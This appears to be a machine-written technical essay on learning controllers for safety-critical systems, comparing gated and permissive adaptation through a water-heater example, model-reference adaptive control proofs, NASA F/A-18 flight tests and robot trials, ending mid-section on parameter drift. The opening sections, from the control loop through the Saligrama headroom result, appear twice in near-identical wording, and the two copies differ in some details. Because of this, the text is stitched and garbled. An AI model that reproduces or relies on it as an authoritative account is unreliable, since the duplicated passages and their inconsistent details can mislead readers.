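# Gated and permissive adaptation in learning controllers for safety-critical systems

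## What a learning controller changes, and where permission can be required

A learning controller changes its own parameters or policy using data gathered while it runs a physical system. Aircraft, insulin pumps and robots are the usual candidates because they meet conditions that designers cannot fully measure beforehand, such as a damaged wing, a change in a patient's response to insulin, or a worn gripper. Learning also makes a controller hard to approve, because engineers normally install the controller they tested, and a learning controller stops matching its test results once it starts to learn.

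Designers handle changes made by a learning controller in two broad ways. Under permissive adaptation, changes take effect by default and are limited or undone after signs of harm. Under gated adaptation, a change takes effect only after passing a stated test.

### The control loop

*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) uses a water heater as its running example, which is simple enough to introduce the basic terms. Cold water enters a tank at a varying temperature and rate, hot water leaves at the same rate, and an electric element heats the water to a setpoint that an operator chooses. The tank, water and element make up the plant, the physical system under control. A sensor measures the outflow temperature. The controller compares that measurement with the setpoint and computes how much power to send to the element. This changes the water temperature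 and therefore the next measurement, and the loop repeats.

The heater has a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which adds three terms based on the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Its parameters are three numbers, called gains, that set the weight of each term. Diemert and Weber define the hazard as outflow above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds. The safe set contains the plant states that break no such limit. A second program monitors the heater and adjusts the gains to try to bring the water to a raised setpoint in under 60 seconds. Large gains help meet that goal, but they can make the temperature overshoot, so smaller gains are better for staying within the 90 °C limit.

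Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the general case as u = π_k(x, r), where a policy π turns the plant's state x and a reference r into a control input u. The subscript k indexes time steps, so the policy itself can change from one step to the next.

In a fixed controller, an engineer sets the gains and the rule never changes. The heater still sends more power when colder water arrives, but it does so under the same rule. Other controllers learn their parameters from data and then freeze them before operation begins. Schoellig and colleagues call this offline learning. A frozen neural network may be opaque or wrong, but earlier test results still describe it. Only a controller that learns during operation (online learning) loses that property.

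*Neural Barriers* (2026) compares the last two in a physical experiment with obstacles and wind, and reports that the version trained offline stayed safe throughout. A version learning online was steadier at the start if it had a warm start (some learning before the run). With online learning alone, its predictions of the forces missing from the basic model came close to the measured forces only after about 35 seconds. Training in advance therefore did well here, at least where it had prepared the controller for the wind it met.

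### What happens when the evidence is missing

Suppose the heater's second program proposes larger gains, which are called a candidate update until they act on the plant. The record so far is three days of ordinary use, which shows no problems but is weak evidence. A permissive design installs the new gains and relies on a monitor, which watches the running system for signs of harm. A gated design keeps the old gains. Both designs would end up with the same gains if the evidence were plentiful and clear, so they differ in what they do by default when it isn't.

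*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate as a rule that uses evidence to decide whether a candidate update should run. The rule balances the risk of accepting a harmful update (a wrong permission) against the risk of rejecting a useful one (a wrong refusal). One version admits a candidate only if the lower confidence bound on its improvement over the current system is positive. If the estimated improvement is 2 points, with an interval from −3 to +7, this gate rejects the candidate. A permissive rule would keep the same candidate, because it removes a change only when the upper bound falls below zero. The two rules disagree exactly when the interval includes zero, which is most of the time early in a system's life.

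### When smooth running carries no information

One might expect the interval to shrink if everyone just waits. Often it doesn't. Put some invented numbers on the heater. Let x be the number of degrees by which the tank exceeds the inflow, and u the power in kilowatts. Each second,

x(k+1) − x(k) = −a·x(k) + b·u(k),

where a is the share of the tank that the inflow replaces and b is the warming per kilowatt. The controller has to learn a and b. With inflow at 10 °C and a setpoint of 60 °C, x is 50, and say the element holds it there at a steady 10 kW. Nothing changes, so 50a = 10b, and all the data can ever show is that b is five times a. The pair a = 0.02, b = 0.1 fits every measurement. So does a = 0.04, b = 0.2, which describes a tank holding half as much water, perhaps because sediment has filled the rest. A month of perfect running cannot tell them apart. Yet the half-full tank warms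 twice as fast when the power rises, and gains tuned for the full tank may overshoot in it.

The data lack persistent excitation, which is enough continuing variation in the plant's signals to identify its unknown parameters. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (Oveissi and Goel, 2026) gives the formal condition. Let φ be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, which for the heater is (−x, u). There must be a window length N and a number α > 0 such that the sum of φφᵀ over every window of N steps is at least α times the identity matrix. This means the signals must keep carrying some minimum of information about every combination of parameters. In the steady heater, φ is always (−50, 10), so the sum is zero along the direction in which b rises by five for each unit of a. The parameter values for the full tank and the half-full tank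 lie on a line in that direction.

Signals that vary can also fail the condition. Oveissi and Goel simulated a plant with six unknown parameters and drove it with the sum of two sine waves. Each wave supplies two independent directions, its sine part and its cosine part, so six parameters required three waves. The estimator never reached the true values. The prediction error can't be used to detect this failure, because in this setting it goes to zero whether or not the estimated parameters are right.

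Adding random noise to the input fixed the problem in the simulation, but the noise worsens tracking and increases control effort for as long as it lasts. Oveissi and Goel therefore scale the noise to the estimator's remaining uncertainty, σ = σ₀(p/p₀)^β with β between 0 and 1, where p is the largest eigenvalue of the estimator's covariance matrix. The noise then fades more slowly than the uncertainty, and the estimate still converges. Their proof assumes a stable linear plant with constant parameters. Because p can only fall, the noise would not increase again by itself if a heater began to collect sediment a year later.

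### Three points at which permission can be required

A design can require permission before an informative experiment, before a parameter estimate changes, or before the changed controller acts on the plant.

In the experiment, the heater is now at 85 °C and 15 kW. Raising the power to 17 kW would reveal whether the tank is full or half-full. But if the power stayed there, the water would warm towards 95 °C, crossing the 90 °C limit after about 34 seconds in the full tank and 17 in the half-full one. The safe length of the test therefore depends on how full the tank is, which is what the test is meant to find out. For this heater, a five-second pulse easily avoids the problem. It warms the water by about 1 °C in the full tank or nearly 2 °C in the half-full one, both harmless, and the controller can repeat it once the water has cooled.

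In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) constructs a plant with no such workaround. A device starts with a fixed amount of thermal headroom, d₀. Each command u earns a reward of u and uses up θu² of the headroom, where θ is zero if the device is healthy and positive if it is worn. The sensor reads θu plus noise of variance σ². Until the controller has grounds to treat the device as healthy, it must stay within the headroom a worn device would have, so its squared commands can add up to no more than d₀/θ. Each command provides θ²u²/2σ² of information for distinguishing a healthy device from a worn one, so the total information the controller can gather under this limit is at most θd₀/2σ², however long the run.

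Longer runs require more evidence. Keeping the chance of a violation below 1/T² over T rounds takes about 2 log T units of information. With d₀ = 10 and θ = σ = 1, the ceiling is 5 units, but a run of a thousand rounds needs nearly 14. A healthy device then stays under restrictions meant for a worn one at least some fixed fraction of the time, and the loss grows in proportion to T. Saligrama points out that many analyses of adaptive control assume persistent excitation, and so don't address whether the safety limits allow the experiment that would supply it. The result depends on headroom not recovering once it is used. In a braking example, where the hardest braking is both safe and informative and the controller can repeat it, the loss grows only about as fast as √(T log T). I would guess from the physics that most heaters are like the braking example.

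## What a learning controller changes, and where permission can be required

A learning controller changes its own parameters or policy using data gathered while it runs a physical system. Aircraft, insulin pumps and robots are the usual candidates because they meet conditions that designers cannot fully measure beforehand, such as a damaged wing, a shift in a patient's response to insulin, or wear in a gripper. Learning also makes the controller hard to approve, because engineers normally install the same controller they tested, and a learning controller stops matching its test results once it starts to learn.

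Designers deal with this in two broad ways. Permissive adaptation lets changes take effect by default, then limits or undoes them after signs of harm. Gated adaptation lets a change take effect only after it passes a stated test.

### The control loop

Diemert and Weber (2022) use a water heater as the running example in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, and it is simple enough to introduce the basic vocabulary. Cold water enters a tank at a varying temperature and rate, an electric element heats it to a setpoint that an operator chooses, and hot water leaves at the same rate as the cold water enters. The tank, water and element make up the plant, the physical system under control. A sensor measures the temperature of the outflow. The controller compares that measurement with the setpoint and computes how much power to send to the element. The power changes the water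 temperature and therefore the next measurement, and the loop repeats.

The heater has a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which adds terms for the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Its parameters are three gains, which set the weight of each term. Diemert and Weber define the hazard as outflow above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds. The safe set is the set of plant states that break no such limit. A second program observes the heater and adjusts the gains, aiming to bring the water to a raised setpoint in under 60 seconds. Large gains help meet that goal, but they can overshoot, so the 90 °C limit favours small ones.

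*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives the general case as u = π_k(x, r), where a policy π turns the plant's state x and a reference r into a control input u. The subscript k counts time steps, so the policy itself can differ from one step to the next.

A fixed controller always follows the same rule, with gains chosen by an engineer. The heater draws more power when colder water arrives because the same rule is responding to a different input. Other controllers get their parameters from data, which are then frozen before operation begins. Schoellig and colleagues call this offline learning. A frozen neural network may be opaque or wrong, but earlier test results still describe it. Only learning during operation (online learning) makes those results out of date.

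*Neural Barriers* (2026) compares offline and online versions of one controller in a physical experiment with obstacles and wind. The version trained offline stayed safe throughout. The online version was steadier at the beginning if it had a warm start (some learning before the run). With online learning alone, its predictions of the effects missing from the basic model did not come close to the measured effects until about 35 seconds into the run. Training in advance therefore worked well here, at least for the kind of wind the training had covered.

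### What happens when the evidence is missing

Suppose the heater's second program proposes larger gains, which are called a candidate update until they act on the plant. The record so far is three days of ordinary use, which shows no problems but proves little. A permissive design installs the new gains and relies on a monitor, the component that watches the running system for signs of harm. A gated design keeps the old gains. The two designs differ in what they do when evidence is lacking, since both would end up with the same gains if the evidence were plentiful and clear.

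*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate as a rule that turns evidence into a decision on whether a candidate should run. The rule trades the risk of accepting a harmful update (a wrong permission) against the risk of rejecting a useful one (a wrong refusal). One version admits a candidate only if the lower confidence bound on its improvement over the current system is positive. If the estimated improvement is 2 points, with an interval from −3 to +7, that gate rejects the candidate. A permissive rule would keep the change until the upper bound fell below zero, so the two rules disagree exactly when the interval includes zero, as it does here.

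### When smooth running carries no information

One might expect the interval to shrink if everyone just waits. Often it doesn't. Put some invented numbers on the heater. Let x be the number of degrees by which the tank exceeds the inflow, and u the power in kilowatts. Each second,

x(k+1) − x(k) = −a·x(k) + b·u(k),

where a is the share of the tank that the inflow replaces and b is the warming per kilowatt. The controller has to learn a and b. With inflow at 10 °C and a setpoint of 60 °C, x is 50, and say the element holds it there at a steady 10 kW. Nothing changes, so 50a = 10b, and all the data can ever show is that b is five times a. The pair a = 0.02, b = 0.1 fits every measurement. So does a = 0.04, b = 0.2, which describes a tank holding half as much water, perhaps because sediment has filled the rest. A month of perfectly steady running cannot tell them apart. Yet the half-full tank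 warms twice as fast when the power rises, and gains tuned for the full tank may overshoot in it.

The data lack persistent excitation, which is enough continuing variation in the plant's signals to identify its unknown parameters. Oveissi and Goel (2026) give the formal condition in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*. The signals that multiply the unknown parameters form a vector φ, which for the heater is (−x, u). There must be a window length N and a number α > 0 such that, over every window of N steps, the sum of φφᵀ is at least α times the identity matrix. Less formally, the signals must keep carrying some minimum of information about every combination of parameters. In the steady heater, φ is always (−50, 10), and the sum is zero along the direction in which b rises by five for each unit of a. The parameters of the full tank and the half-full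 tank both lie on a line in that direction.

Signals that vary over time can also fail the condition. Oveissi and Goel simulated a plant with six unknown parameters and drove it with the sum of two sine waves. Each wave supplies two independent directions, its sine part and its cosine part, so six parameters require at least three waves. With only two, the estimator never reached the true values. The prediction error can't be used to detect this failure, because in this setting it goes to zero whether or not the estimates are correct.

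Adding random noise to the input fixed the problem in the simulation, but it worsens tracking and raises control effort while it lasts. Oveissi and Goel therefore scale the noise to the estimator's remaining uncertainty, σ = σ₀(p/p₀)^β with β between 0 and 1, where p is the largest eigenvalue of the estimator's covariance matrix. The noise fades more slowly than the uncertainty, and the estimate still converges. Their proof assumes a stable linear plant with constant parameters. Because p can only fall, the noise would not return by itself if, for example, a heater began to collect sediment a year later.

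### Three points at which permission can be required

A design can require permission before an informative experiment, before a parameter estimate changes, or before the changed controller acts on the plant.

Suppose the heater in the experiment is now at 85 °C and 15 kW. Raising the power to 17 kW would show whether the tank is full or half-full. If the power stayed at 17 kW, the water would head for 95 °C, passing 90 °C after about 34 seconds in the full tank and 17 seconds in the half-full one. The safe length of the test therefore depends on how full the tank is, which is what the test is meant to find out. This problem is easy to avoid with the heater, because a five-second pulse warms the water by only about 1 °C in the full tank or nearly 2 °C in the half-full one. Both increases are harmless, and the controller can repeat the pulse once the water has cooled.

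Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, constructs a plant with no such workaround. A device starts with a fixed stock of thermal headroom, d₀. Each command u earns a reward of u and uses θu² of the headroom, where θ is zero if the device is healthy and positive if it is worn. The sensor reads θu plus noise of variance σ². Until the controller has grounds to treat the device as healthy, it must choose commands that a worn device could tolerate, so their squares can sum to at most d₀/θ, with θ at its worn value. Each command provides θ²u²/2σ² of information for telling healthy from worn, so the total information can never exceed θd₀/2σ², however long the run.

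The evidence required grows with the length of the run. Keeping the chance of a violation below 1/T² over T rounds takes about 2 log T units of information. With d₀ = 10 and θ = σ = 1, information is capped at 5 units, but a run of a thousand rounds needs nearly 14. On those numbers, Saligrama's bound gives a healthy device at most about a 41% chance of ever escaping the worn device's budget. Saligrama points out that many analyses of adaptive control assume persistent excitation and so do not address whether the safety limits allow the experiment that would supply it. The result depends on headroom that is never restored once used. In a braking example, where the hardest braking is both safe and informative and the controller can repeat it, the loss relative to a controller that knew the truth grows only about as fast as √(T log T). The heater is more like the braking example because it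 cools between pulses.

Deciding whether to permit a change to the estimate means deciding which data to trust. The heater could hold a and b fixed whenever φ barely changes or the temperature probe looks faulty. Luo and colleagues give an example of the harm bad data can do from a simulated robot study, in which one run saved a faulty success checker. Of the 699 later attempts that the checker passed as successes, 91% were failures. That run finished with a 4.6% success rate, against 15.5% and 23.6% for two sibling runs without the checker. Three runs is a small sample, but the mechanism is clear. A corrupted estimate can also make a later test of the candidate unreliable if that test relies on the same model.

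The last chance to refuse a candidate comes when it is ready to take over the element. Many adaptive controllers have no such moment. They recompute the control law from the latest estimate at every sample, so changing the estimate also changes the controller. To gate only the controller changes, a designer has to separate the two, so that the estimate keeps updating in the background while the old gains run the plant. Even then, a gate at this point covers only part of the danger. Luo and colleagues distinguish harm during exploration and testing from harm after acceptance, when the revised system may leave the conditions for which engineers built its monitors.

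### Strategies for assurance, and types of adaptation

*Towards Patterns for Handling Safety Critical Adaptive Control Software* (Hauge and Stølen, 2011) describes adaptation as a loop of monitoring, detecting, deciding and acting. It describes the safety problem as showing that the system is still safe after each pass. Their design-pattern paper, *SACS* (2011), sets out three strategies for showing this.

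One option is to constrain the adaptation mechanism so that it cannot reach an unsafe configuration. Permission is then granted at once for a whole region of possible controllers. *SafeAdapt* (2026) confines a policy's updates to a certified set while the policy learns a new task. In small simulated grid worlds, it was the only method tested that still chose safe actions in every safety-critical state of the old task. The guarantee covers only the old task, and an operator facing new conditions would want more than that.

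Checking each adaptation at run time, before committing it, is the strategy closest to a gate in the ordinary sense. The remaining strategy restricts the states in which the adaptive controller has authority. For example, the heater's controller might adapt freely below 80 °C and hand over to a simpler fallback controller, trusted in advance, above that. Permission depends on the plant's state, and no one examines the individual changes, so this strategy fits a permissive design well.

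Diemert and Weber classify adaptations by their effect on the safety case, which is the argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use.

| Type | Defining condition | Water-heater version |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-interference | The adaptation does not affect safety-critical functions | Gains change freely; an independent monitor closes a valve and cuts the power within 2 seconds if the outflow passes 90 °C |
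| I: static assurance | Designers define every option in advance and show it safe across the whole operating domain | Ten sets of gains, each cleared by analysis and simulation |
| II: constrained assurance | Designers define every option in advance, but each is safe only under stated conditions | Aggressive gains for fast inflow below 2 °C, installed once measurements confirm those conditions |
| III: dynamic assurance | Designers cannot define the options in advance, so the system assesses them at run time | A neural network whose new weights must first pass a suite of simulations |

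Whether a system learns does not determine its type. A learning algorithm that only picks among the ten cleared sets of gains is still Type I, because a poor choice reduces performance but not safety. Type II is awkward because each adaptation must tighten the conditions of use. Read literally, this means an ordinary adaptation cannot restore gentler gains when the inflow warms in spring, so the safety case has to cover the change of season some other way. Diemert and Weber concede that one water heater is not enough to validate the scheme, and that they would probably recommend the independent monitor for a real heater.

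Their Type III rules require the safety case to argue that the system will not apply an option it has found to be unsafe. Taken alone, this wording would allow a candidate whose test was inconclusive, which is a permissive default. The worked example is stricter because the system applies new weights only after they pass the simulations. It then counts the time the outflow spends within 5% of the 90 °C limit and resets the controller if the total passes a threshold, for instance 60 seconds in the last hour. Real designs similarly fall between the gated and permissive extremes, with a gate before the change and a monitor after it.

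## How permissive adaptation works, and the case for it

The standard permissive design is model-reference adaptive control. An engineer writes a reference model, a simple equation for how the plant should respond to commands, and the controller keeps adjusting its gains until the real plant responds the same way. Designers rely on a proof, worked out once in advance, that the adjustment rule behaves well, rather than testing each adjustment. For a plant with one unknown parameter, the proof takes a few lines.

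### A controller with one adjustable gain

Let x be an aircraft's roll rate and x' its rate of change. The pilot's stick sets a command r, and the controller sends a signal u to the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft. The plant is

x' = ax + u,

where a is unknown. In a healthy aircraft a is negative, because the wings resist rolling and any roll dies out. Damage can weaken this damping. If a becomes positive, a small roll feeds itself and grows.

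The reference model is

x_m' = −a_m·x_m + r,

where the engineer picks a positive a_m to give a response that pilots like. The control law is u = −kx + r, with an adjustable gain k. Substituting it into the plant gives x' = (a − k)x + r, which matches the reference model exactly when k equals k* = a + a_m. The controller cannot compute k* because it does not know a. It can compute the tracking error, e = x − x_m, by running the reference model alongside the aircraft. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

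e' = −a_m·e − (k − k*)x.

The adaptation law, the rule that turns this error into a change of gain, is

k' = γex,

where γ is a positive learning rate. Suppose the aircraft is rolling right, so x is positive, and rolling faster than the model, so e is positive too. The gain then rises and the ailerons oppose the roll more strongly. If the aircraft rolls right more slowly than the model, the gain falls.

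To show that this works, define a quantity V that combines the tracking error with the error in the gain:

V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ).

V is never negative, and it reaches zero only when both errors do. Its rate of change is

V' = e·e' + (k − k*)k'/γ
= −a_m·e² − (k − k*)ex + (k − k*)ex
= −a_m·e².

The two terms containing the unknown k* cancel, which is why k' = γex was chosen. V therefore falls whenever there is tracking error, and never rises.

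### What the proof guarantees

Since V cannot exceed its starting value V(0), the tracking error stays within √(2V(0)) of zero, and the gain stays within √(2γV(0)) of k*. A bounded command keeps x_m bounded, so x and u are bounded as well. The integral of e² over all time is at most V(0)/a_m. Because e can change only at a bounded rate, it cannot keep spiking, even ever more briefly, without making this integral infinite. The tracking error must therefore converge to zero (Barbalat's lemma).

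The proof does not show that k reaches k*, because the gain stops changing once e is zero, whatever its value. Take a healthy aircraft with a = −2 and a reference model with a_m = 2, so that the correct gain is 0. A fault then changes a to 1, which makes the correct gain 3. The pilot gives no command, and a gust leaves the aircraft rolling at 1 degree per second. Solving the equations exactly shows that the roll rate peaks at √(1 + 1/γ) and then dies away, while the gain settles at 1 + √(1 + γ). The final gain therefore depends on the learning rate γ. It is about 2.4 with γ = 1 and 4 with γ = 8. Both values stabilise the aircraft, but neither equals the correct gain of 3.

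If the pilot then holds a steady roll command, the roll rate stays away from zero, so any error in the gain keeps producing tracking error, and k converges to 3. A constant signal is enough because this plant has only one unknown, unlike the water heater.

The proof also does little to show that the system stays in the safe set. With γ = 1, the roll rate climbs from 1 to about 1.4 degrees per second before it falls. If the safety limit were 1.2, the controller would exceed it while still meeting every guarantee in the proof. The bound √(2V(0)) doesn't help much, because it is about 3.2 here and depends on k*, which nobody knows at the time.

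All of this rests on several assumptions:

- The plant has the assumed form, with one state and one unknown number.
- That number is constant, or changes slowly compared with the learning.
- The effect of u is known. The proof can tolerate an unknown strength if the sign is right, but with reversed ailerons the law would push the gain in the harmful direction.
- The sensor reports x exactly and without delay.
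- The ailerons deliver whatever u the controller requests.
- Nothing else pushes on the aircraft while it adapts. A steady outside force can leave an error that no value of k removes, and the gain may keep moving (parameter drift, which the next section covers).

No real aircraft meets all six. The practical question is how far adaptation still helps when they hold only roughly.

### The arguments for adapting by default

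Faults can leave no time for a test. In the example above, the old gain is 0 and the fault has made a equal to 1, so any roll doubles about every 0.7 seconds and grows nearly 150-fold in five seconds. A gate that needed five seconds of flight data would keep the old gain in place while the roll grew, and would finish its test too late to help.

Refusing an update is also only as safe as the existing gains, which may already be unsafe. The gain of 0 that was exactly right for the healthy aircraft lets the damaged one diverge. The Advanced Controls Research Lab, whose members supported tests of an adaptive controller on a piloted Learjet, reported that the controller let pilots fly configurations that were "unflyable" without it. This claim comes from an informal progress note by people close to the project, with no ratings or measurements, so it is more useful as an illustration than as proof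 of the benefit.

Without adaptation, engineers could choose a single fixed gain strong enough to keep the aircraft stable under every fault they expect, but its response to the pilot would still change. A gain of 6 would keep the roll stable for any a below 6. However, the steady roll rate under a command r is then r/(6 − a), which is r/8 in the healthy aircraft and r/5 in the damaged one. The same stick deflection would produce 60% more roll after the fault, when the pilot is already busy dealing with the damage. Adaptation aims to restore the original response as well as stability. *Online Robust Control in Large Uncertainty* argues more broadly that present methods for designing one controller to tolerate modelling errors can handle only small errors. It proposes learning during operation, with a guarantee that limits the number of mistakes, though a safety engineer may still find that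 limit too high.

Engineers could also prepare a separate controller for each fault, as in Diemert and Weber's scheme of options approved in advance. Allard, Flageat and colleagues argue in *Getting robots back on track by reconstituting control in unexpected situations* (2026) that such designs quickly become complicated as the list of faults grows and can perform worse in situations not on the list.

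The remaining argument is that some useful data can be collected only during operation. Nobody has flight records of an aircraft with this particular damage before the damage happens, and models of even a healthy aircraft can be inaccurate. *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)* (Miller, 2014) describes a NASA experiment in which an F/A-18 fighter used its ailerons to imitate the structural vibration of a large rocket. The ailerons were more effective than the simulation had predicted, so the vibration was slightly more unstable than planned.

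A gated controller could also estimate a in the background while the aircraft flew on the old gain, so this argument is stronger when the missing facts concern settings that the old controller never uses. In Miller's example, NASA let an algorithm adjust an F/A-18's control surfaces in cruise while it measured fuel flow. Over six flights it consistently found settings that burned less fuel, typically by 1% to 2% and at best by about 3%. Measuring fuel flow at a new setting requires moving the surfaces there. But saving fuel is not urgent, so the example supports experimenting in flight, though not removing every test beforehand. The case for adapting by default is strongest right after a fault, when the arguments about time and the old controller also apply.

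### Piloted flights with simulated failures

In 2011 NASA tested model-reference adaptation over ten flights of the same F/A-18. In *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues compared a fixed controller with three adaptive layers added to it. The fixed controller used onboard aerodynamic tables to work out which surface movements would produce the response the pilot asked for. The researchers altered those tables to make a healthy aircraft fly like a damaged one. One simulated fault removed 80% of the pitch damping. Another cut the roll damping by 117%, which reversed its sign, as in the example with a = 1.

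The simplest adaptive layer had effectively one gain per axis, and its roll law was k' = γex apart from some constant multipliers and a sign convention. This law over-adapted in some simulator runs and became unstable, so a second version added a term that restrains the gains and slows learning during large motions. The third version also had an extra parameter in each axis to cancel outside disturbances.

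Pilots flew chasing and formation tasks and rated the aircraft's handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1, meaning satisfactory without improvement. With the pitch fault and only the fixed controller, one pilot worked so hard to control pitch while bringing the target into his sights that he could not keep enough airspeed for the fine tracking that followed. All three adaptive layers improved the ratings for bringing the target into the sights but did little for fine tracking, and both pilots found them somewhat unpredictable. With the roll fault, the most complex layer restored the fine-tracking ratings to Level 1, where they had been for the healthy aircraft.

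The clearest benefit came from another fault, in which moving the stick sideways also commanded some pitch. Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, had three pilots fly with this fault. For fine tracking, a chart in Miller's overview shows ratings improving from 5, 4 and 3 with the fixed controller to 3, 2 and 2 with the most complex adaptive one, the same as for the healthy aircraft. When Schaefer and colleagues froze the left stabilator (a tail surface that helps control both pitch and roll), the adaptive layers greatly reduced one pilot's roll error, but the ratings showed no clear trend.

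With two or three pilots per fault, a difference of one point may mean little. The faults also suited the controllers. Hanson and colleagues note that the damping changes correspond very closely to the parameters that the adaptive layers adjust, so the choice of faults nearly guaranteed that the proof's most important assumption would hold.

The tests also revealed a problem when the aircraft was healthy, a condition for which NASA's designers had set a "do no harm" requirement. The two simpler versions kept their Level 1 ratings, but the only pilot who flew the most complex version without a fault gave it a worse rating, a 5, for bringing the target into his sights. Its disturbance parameter was changing the pitch response while he was trying to learn it.

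During one formation task, the second version caused a severe roll oscillation. The wingtip vortex of the aircraft in front pressed unevenly on the wings, producing a steady roll error that no damping gain could remove. The law multiplied this error by the roll rate, as in k' = γex. Over a few seconds, it moved the gain from the correct value through zero to the opposite sign, which roughly doubled the original fault. Hanson and colleagues propose filtering steady errors out of the roll channel, a method that had already worked in pitch.

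The pilot switched on the adaptive layer as a separate mode, with the fixed controller always underneath. The researchers chose to fly at 25,000 feet and 240 knots so that the aircraft had enough height to recover and so that even an unexpected combination of control-surface movements could not overload the structure. The production flight computer also checked for faults and monitored the limits on flight conditions. The flights therefore support adapting by default inside a well-protected region, with a working fixed controller in reserve.

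### A simulation in which adaptation narrowed the margins

A pilot can try only a few faults, and only at chosen severities. In *An Adaptive Control Technology for Flight Safety*, Crespo, Matsutani and Annaswamy (2010) ran a broader comparison in simulation. They used NASA's Generic Transport Model, a scaled-down airliner whose simulation tracks 278 states, and added an adaptive layer to a fixed controller that pilots had approved. For each of eleven faults or other departures from normal, they increased the severity until the aircraft failed one of nine requirements, such as following speed commands or keeping structural loads within limits. The severity at that point is the safety margin for that fault and requirement.

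Adaptation improved three of about a hundred margins, all for a combined loss of pitch stiffness and roll damping. The margin for following roll commands grew by 12%, for following speed commands by 3%, and for avoiding rapid oscillation by 26%. Even with this fault, performance collapsed suddenly at about 88% of the largest loss tested.

Most of the other margins shrank, and the left aileron was the worst case. The fixed controller met the roll-command requirement even with that aileron completely lost or jammed at up to three-quarters of full deflection. By the published margins, the adaptive controller failed the same requirement once the aileron had lost about 28% of its effect. At a loss of about 95%, the adaptive controller became unstable so abruptly that a pilot would have had no time to react. Crespo and colleagues attribute that instability entirely to the adaptation.

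The adaptive design used a mathematical operation called projection to keep its gains within a preset range. For many of the faults, the range was evidently too wide or the learning too fast. In the idealised linear setting, any positive learning rate γ is acceptable, and γ drops out of V' = −a_m·e². Crespo and colleagues found that nonlinear behaviour and time delays change this, since rates that are too small make the adaptation useless and rates that are too large cause oscillations. They call the adaptive layer overly aggressive, so a gentler one might have scored better. Still, they had chosen its settings by looking at the response to several faults, roughly as a careful engineer would, and success on those faults turned out to be poor evidence about the rest.

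### A robot that adapts between commands

Allard and colleagues ran many more physical trials, using a method called FLAIR (Fast Learning-based Adaptation for Immediate Recovery) on a small tracked robot that takes two commands, forward speed and turning rate. FLAIR sits between the driver and the robot's existing controller. It learns from the onboard sensors what motion each command actually produces, then compares 10,201 possible commands and sends the one whose predicted result is closest to what the driver wanted. As soon as a new model is ready, FLAIR uses it for the next command, without a separate trial. Processing the data and updating the model takes at most about 225 milliseconds.

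The researchers simulated damage by slowing the robot's tracks, for example by running the right one at 70% of its commanded speed. They used an automatic driver so that human skill would not affect the results. The 740 runs took about 19 hours of driving, with 20 runs for each method on each circuit. The table gives the median increase in tracking error compared with an undamaged robot.

| Circuit section | Driver alone | FLAIR | Fixed feedback (LQR) | L1 adaptive control |
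|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicane, constant damage | 39.6% | 7.5% | 14.2% | 7.4% |
| Chicane, changing damage | 39.3% | 17.1% | 24.6% | 30.3% |
| Slippery ramp | 29.8% | −0.3% | 15.1% | 22.4% |
| Simulated wind | 40.8% | 10.3% | 20.6% | 33.8% |
| Obstacles and vibration | 36.8% | 16.6% | 23.1% | 25.6% |

According to Allard and colleagues' summary figure, FLAIR removed 74.4% of the added error. On the undamaged robot, it increased error by a median of only 0.7%.

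The LQR column matters most for the choice between fixed and adaptive control, because LQR (linear quadratic regulator) corrects errors with constant gains and learns nothing. It still removed roughly half of the added error, so the benefit of learning is the further improvement from there to FLAIR's results. L1 adaptive control, which estimates the disturbance at each step and compensates for it, did worse than the fixed gains on four of the five sections. Allard and colleagues tuned it on the chicane and kept those settings throughout, so a specialist might have tuned it to perform better. Even so, whether adaptation beat fixed gains depended on the kind of adaptation.

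As in the F/A-18 tests, much of the damage had a form that the method was built to handle. FLAIR's main model describes a fault as a scaling of the left or right track speed, and the researchers created the damage and the wind by scaling those speeds. The slippery ramp and the obstacles fit the model less closely, but FLAIR still had the lowest error on both. This version does not cover sideways forces that act independently of the tracks.

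FLAIR also works within limits. It can choose only from a fixed range of commands, and the robot's original controller still drives the motors. It discounts outlying measurements before learning from them, a small gate on the data, and discards its model when it detects that the situation has changed. It cannot compensate for a fault that requires more force than the motors can produce, and Allard and colleagues state that it will fail if the sensors fail completely.

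The researchers also tried a less constrained learner on the same robot, a reinforcement-learning program that began with no training and learned corrections to the driver's commands by trial and error. According to the supplement to *Getting Robots Back On Track*, the program often drove the robot away from its target, so the researchers ended any run in which the distance to the target grew by more than a metre. The program never finished the chicane, and they did not risk it on the harder circuits. No other method had to be stopped. Stopping is a good fallback for a small robot on a laboratory floor, but an aircraft needs a fallback that keeps it flying.

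## How permissive adaptation becomes unstable

A steady disturbance and a short actuator delay both violate the assumptions of the stability proof. Each is harmless to a well-chosen fixed controller, but together they can make an adaptive controller unstable after hours of good performance.

### A gain that drifts while the error shrinks

Let x be the roll rate of an aircraft with slightly more fuel in one wing, which adds a constant push d:

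x' = u + d.

The pilot gives no command, so the reference model stays at zero and the tracking error is x. The control law is u = −kx, and the adaptation law becomes k' = γx².

With a fixed gain, x would settle at d/k. The adaptive gain changes slowly enough for x to stay close to that value, so k' is about γd²/k². Integrating gives

k ≈ (3γd²t)^(1/3).

No finite gain eliminates the error, so the gain never stops growing. The table uses γ = d = 1, illustrative values that do not describe a real aircraft.

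| Time | Gain k | Error x |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| 10 minutes | 12 | 0.08 |
| 1 hour | 22 | 0.045 |
| 2 hours | 28 | 0.036 |
| 2 hours 52 minutes | 31 | 0.032 |

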